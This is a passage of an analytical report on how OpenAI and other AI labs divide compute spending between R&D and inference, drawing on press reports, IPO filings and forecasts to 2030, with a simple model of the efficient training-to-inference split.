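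The true amount may be much smaller. Zitron reports that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If that was mainly the 20% revenue share, Microsoft earned about $1.5 billion from the products the share covers. OpenAI spent about 34 cents on inference for paying users per dollar of revenue, and at that rate the compute would have cost Microsoft roughly $0.5 billion. However, this calculation leaves out any uses of the models that were not subject to the revenue share, and Microsoft might have had some.

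Epoch AI leaves out the chips used for this inference. OpenAI earned money from the inference, just as it does from its own, but it couldn't move those chips to research when it wanted a bigger training run, so they don't belong in a measure of the choices OpenAI made.

### How other companies divide their compute

Epoch AI has made similar breakdowns for Anthropic (all of 2025), MiniMax (the first nine months) and Z.ai (the first six months).

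| Company | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, press reports | $8.3 billion | $8.0 billion | 51% | $0.64 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft's charges | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 62% | $0.81 |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $0.91 |
| MiniMax | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $2.68 |
| Z.ai | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $6.78 |

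The companies with less revenue spend a larger share on R&D because a competitive model requires a lot of it, even if there are few customers. The Chinese companies' shares are also high because they publish models that others can run on their own chips, and those users pay for the inference themselves. MiniMax's $142 million for nine months is hard to reconcile with the $141 million that Denain and Wu used for the twelve months ending on the same date, but an error of that kind would not bring MiniMax's share near OpenAI's.

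Anthropic is the closest comparison, but its figures are the least certain. They come from The Information's reports of projections made in December 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training its models was all its R&D compute, and calculated inference spending from a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to its models. Epoch AI estimates that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Excluding the compute for these sales, as OpenAI's accounts do, would raise Anthropic's R&D share from 60% to about 67%.

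### What the stock-market filings add

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It filed an amendment with third-quarter results a week later. The filing has one line for "compute and infrastructure" and doesn't divide it between R&D and inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that line as $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months.

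Anthropic's compute spending in the fourth quarter can be worked out from a ratio in its filing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in 67 to 69 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter. Revenue was $2.04 billion, so compute cost about $3 billion for the quarter and about $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion for the year. Press reports put the year at $6.8 billion, which was about 8% too low unless the filing's "infrastructure" includes costs the reports left out. If the reports of OpenAI's cloud bill were too low by the same proportion, the bill would have been about $17.7 billion.

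Anthropic's 2025 operating loss was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Epoch AI based its breakdown on projections that included a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Compute explains only about $0.6 billion of the difference, so most of it must come from other costs or from the different definitions of loss.

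Sacra reports $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure spending and $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At 2025's gross margin of 40%, serving that much revenue would have cost about $20 billion, which is more than all of that spending, so the margin must have improved considerably. Palazzolo cites a margin of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the share of revenue left after paying for all inference over those nine months, inference cost about $5 billion, or 27% of the compute and infrastructure spending. If the margin leaves out the cost of serving free users, as OpenAI's 70% did, inference cost more.

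The filing also leaves the role of the cloud companies unclear. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that the company doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. Epoch AI's estimate that partner sales use 10% of Anthropic's compute is probably out of date.

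CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had also filed for an IPO, but confidentially. The company said then that it had not decided when to go public and that "it may be a while", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. By late October, Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, expected the IPO in 2027. OpenAI had not published its filing by early December 2026. A public version could show where OpenAI books free users' inference and Microsoft's revenue share, but if it follows Anthropic's example, it will not divide compute between R&D and inference.

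## How does OpenAI expect the mix to change by 2030, and can the growth continue?

In February 2026, OpenAI forecast that R&D would take about two-thirds of its compute spending through 2030. That would reverse the shift towards inference that occurred in 2025, and it contradicts the common expectation that inference will soon dominate as more people use AI. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, but reports of the newer forecasts give only total spending, not the split between R&D and inference.

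### The forecasts by date

| Date of forecast | Period | R&D compute | Inference | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | 2025 | over $9 billion | | |
| Autumn 2025 | 2026 | $19 billion | | |
| Autumn 2025 | to 2030 | | over $150 billion | |
| February 2026, internal | 2026 | $32 billion | | |
| February 2026, internal | 2027 | about $65 billion | | |
| February 2026, internal | to 2030 | nearly $440 billion | about $225 billion | $665 billion |
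| February 2026, investor target | to 2030 | | | about $600 billion |
| May 2026, court testimony | 2026 | | | $50 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | 2026 to 2030 | | | $856 billion, including infrastructure |

OpenAI's autumn 2025 forecast was close to actual spending in its first year. It put training at over $9 billion (The Decoder, 2025), and R&D compute came to $8.3 billion according to press reports, or $10.6 billion based on Microsoft's charges. The same article says inference could cost over $150 billion "by 2030", which must be a total for several years. At the time, OpenAI expected $200 billion of revenue and a $38 billion cash surplus in 2030, so a $150 billion inference bill in that year alone would have left almost nothing for R&D.

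That autumn, The Information published a chart of OpenAI's projections in which R&D compute grew fastest in 2026 and levelled off by 2027 or 2028. Total R&D would cost about 45% of revenue in 2030, or about $90 billion on revenue of $200 billion. Around $40 billion of that would be mostly pay, leaving about $50 billion for R&D compute.

In the February forecast, spending passed that level in 2027. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure in earlier investor documents was $15 billion, including research, so the forecast for that year had more than doubled.

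"Training" in the February figures probably means all R&D compute, because The Information describes the $665 billion as the cost of running and training OpenAI's AI, with no third category for experiments. If some research compute is in the other $225 billion, R&D's share is higher than 66%.

The $225 billion figure for inference looks low, though. OpenAI expected roughly $680 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030, about 27% more than it had forecast in the autumn. Inference would take 33% of that revenue, leaving a gross margin of 67%. OpenAI forecast margins between 52% and 67%, so it would need to reach the top of its range immediately. At an average margin of 60%, inference would cost about $270 billion and R&D's share would be 62%.

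Within this period, the February plan seems to have R&D's share of compute spending rising sharply in 2026 and 2027 and then falling back to around half by 2030. In 2026, revenue of $30 billion at a 52% margin means about $14 billion of inference, so R&D would take 69% of compute spending. For 2030, OpenAI's forecasts for its separate businesses add up to about $280 billion of revenue, and it expected a cash surplus of $39 billion, so it planned to spend about $240 billion in total. Inference at a 67% margin would take $93 billion, leaving about $150 billion for R&D compute, staff, marketing and other costs. If the costs other than R&D compute came to at least $40 billion, R&D compute would be $110 billion at most, or 54% of all compute spending.

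### What has changed since February

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). The $50 billion covers both developing models and serving them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The February forecast implies a similar amount, about $46 billion.

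The July figure of $856 billion, which the Financial Times reported from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, is harder to compare. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) notes that it is 43% above the target OpenAI gave investors in February, but that it covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. It is 29% above the internal figure of $665 billion.

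The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is how much more a company spends than its business brings in, so revenue plus cash burn roughly equals total spending. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and about $105 billion in 2027, with a cash burn of $40 billion in 2027.

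| | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026, February forecast | $30 billion | $25 billion | $55 billion |
| 2026, December forecast | $35 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion |
| 2027, February forecast | $62 billion | $57 billion | $119 billion |
| 2027, December forecast | $105 billion | $40 billion | $145 billion |

OpenAI has therefore added about $25 billion to each year's spending. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a summary in Chinese, attributes most of the cash burn to compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device.

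The new revenue forecast probably shifts the mix towards inference. At margins of 52% to 67%, $105 billion of revenue in 2027 would require $35 billion to $50 billion of inference, compared with $20 billion to $30 billion under February's forecast. If R&D compute stays at $65 billion, its share of 2027 compute spending falls from around 70–75% to 56–65%. To keep its old share, R&D compute would have to grow by more than the $26 billion that OpenAI added to its spending.

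### Why the two might cost about the same

There is a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to stay close. A company can usually make a model's answers better either by training it more or by letting it compute more for each answer. Suppose quality depends on

a·ln(T) + b·ln(i)

where T is training compute, i is inference compute per query, and a and b measure how much each one helps. The logarithms mean that each doubling adds the same amount of quality. If users send n queries, the total cost is T + n·i.

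Raising T by 1% lets the company cut i by a/b percent without hurting quality. The extra training costs 1% of T, and the cut saves a/b percent of n·i. While the saving is larger than the cost, more training pays for itself, and while it is smaller, less training does. The total is lowest when they are equal:

T ÷ (n·i) = a/b

The number of queries affects the size of the training and inference budgets but not their ratio. If a and b are equal and the number of queries doubles, it is cheapest to increase training by about 41% and cut inference per query by about 29%, which also raises total inference by about 41%. So user growth alone doesn't make inference dominate.

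Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same result and gives an example. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could use ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20. This tradeoff comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that most techniques cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

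The rate varies between techniques. Training a smaller model on more data can cut inference compute to as little as a fifth, for about 16 times more training compute. If that were the only option, the formula would give training 37% of the total. Another technique is to sample many answers and keep one that passes a check. Where checking takes little compute, as with code that has tests, a thousandfold increase in training can replace up to a millionfold increase in sampling, and the formula would give training 67%. These figures come from the ends of each technique's range, not from the exchange rate OpenAI faces, but they suggest that a training share anywhere from a third to two-thirds could be efficient.

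OpenAI's training and inference spending in 2024 was about equal only if at least some experiments count as training. Final training runs cost about $0.5 billion and inference cost $1.8 billion, a training-to-inference ratio of 0.28. If all R&D compute counts as training, the ratio is 2.8. Epoch AI predicts only that neither kind of spending will be more than ten times the other, and both ratios are within that range.

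Experiments probably should count, because they find methods that improve a model without a bigger final run. If quality also rises with the logarithm of experimental compute, the same calculation gives experiments their own share of the budget. But experiments cost nine times as much as final runs in 2024. For the formula to match that, 1% more experiments must have improved OpenAI's models nine times as much as 1% more final training, which is hard to believe. Much of the experimental work was for later models, which the formula ignores.

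OpenAI's rapid growth raises R&D's share of any single year's spending, because R&D in one year produces models that mostly serve users in the next. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, well below the $8 billion it spent on inference in 2025. As growth slows, R&D's share should fall, as it seems to in the February forecast.

Under the formula, moderate departures from the best split also add little to the total cost. When a equals b, a company that splits its spending three to one pays 15% more than necessary for the same quality, and one that splits it ten to one pays 74% more. So the theory is a good argument against inference taking 90% of the budget, but it can't be used to choose between a forecast of two-thirds R&D and one of half. It also fails if companies have already used up the techniques for making inference cheaper, because more users would then mean a larger inference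 share.

### What could move the balance

Demand from agents is the strongest force pushing OpenAI's compute spending towards inference, since an agent can work for hours on a task that once took a single reply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could serve was growing three- or fourfold. OpenAI had already misjudged demand in 2025, when its inference costs quadrupled. It had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, and its gross margin was 33%, against a target of 46%.

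Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes inference costs as plummeting while usage grows even faster, so total spending still rises. In the formula above, a lower price for inference doesn't change the split in dollars, because the optimal amount of compute per answer rises proportionally. But users might not want longer answers, in which case the inference share would fall.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises R&D's share of compute, since the many practice attempts it needs count as R&D. But it can't keep scaling at its early pace for long. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of scaling for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. Research by coding agents may take over as the fastest-growing part of R&D compute.

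Competition makes it hard for OpenAI to cut R&D. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was nearly $17 billion, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI. A company with less revenue than its competitor has fewer queries to pay for, but it needs a competitive model just as much.

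R&D's share of compute spending through 2030 is likely to be closer to half than to two-thirds. The February plan assumed inference margins at the top of OpenAI's range, and OpenAI has since raised its 2027 revenue forecast by 69% but its implied spending by only 22%.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's forecasts of its own cash burn have been poor.

| Forecast made | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Net burn, 2026 to 2030 |
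| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | surplus of $14 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $179 billion |
| May 2026 | | | about $305 billion |
| July 2026 | | | $278 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | |

The December news was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. OpenAI now expects to burn 80% more cash in 2026 than it forecast in February, but the expected total for 2026 and 2027 rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. The new total depends on revenue tripling in 2027. If revenue reached only the $62 billion that OpenAI expected in February and spending stayed at the new level, the burn for 2027 would be $83 billion instead of $40 billion.

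OpenAI had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September, according to 杨, so it can probably cover 2027 either way. After that it needs outside money. If the July forecast still holds, OpenAI will burn another $193 billion between 2028 and 2030. Dina reports that it was still trying to close a scaled-back funding round of $20 billion in December, and that borrowing is expensive for it because the major agencies haven't given it a credit rating. Partners can carry part of the cost. Stan explains that other companies finance much of the construction, so OpenAI's spending could rise between February and July without a matching rise in its burn.

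Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading companies. But it based this on Anthropic's expansion, which is weak evidence of investors' willingness to fund OpenAI. Anthropic has since raised more than $100 billion in its IPO, and its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI.

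### How much room the world's supply leaves

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that capacity into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Capacity | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million |

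OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, and its computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, power will grow about 2.5-fold a year.

The company's budget is consistent with this. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts over 2025, based on the midpoint between the start and end of the year. Its cloud bill was $16.3 billion, or $13 billion per gigawatt. At the same price, $50 billion would buy an average of 3.8 gigawatts in 2026, so OpenAI would end the year with nearly 6. Growing from there to 12 gigawatts would cost about $115 billion in 2027. Implied spending that year is $145 billion, which would leave $30 billion for everything else, the same as in 2026.

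OpenAI has been able to grow this fast partly because it started with a small share of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running yet because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six. OpenAI therefore used between 10% and 15% of the running total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20%.

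A company can expand faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%

They would have all of it before the end of the sixth year. The example is simplified, and they would run out of room sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI were expanding at the same rate.

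After that, the leading companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on new chips and data centres would have to roughly triple annually. The largest cloud companies are on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, which is close to 1% of the world's economic output. If that spending tripled in both 2028 and 2029, it would reach about 9%. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically.

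There were already signs of strain in 2026, but they conflicted. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. In June it reported that the largest cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. By early December, however, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Cheaper chips would help OpenAI in the short run but give cloud companies less reason to add capacity.

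OpenAI's forecasts assume that growth in its compute spending will slow. If spending kept tripling each year from $50 billion in 2026, the total through 2030 would be about $6 trillion, seven times the $856 billion in the July presentation. Reaching $856 billion takes growth of about 65% a year, close to the 70% a year at which the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment, so OpenAI's spending would no longer grow much faster than the industry's. At a steady 65%, OpenAI would spend about $366 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue in the same presentation. The plan therefore probably has spending growing faster than 65% a year up to 2027 and more slowly afterwards. With chips improving by 30% a year, 65% growth in spending would roughly double OpenAI's computing power each year, half the multiple it achieved in 2024 and 2025.
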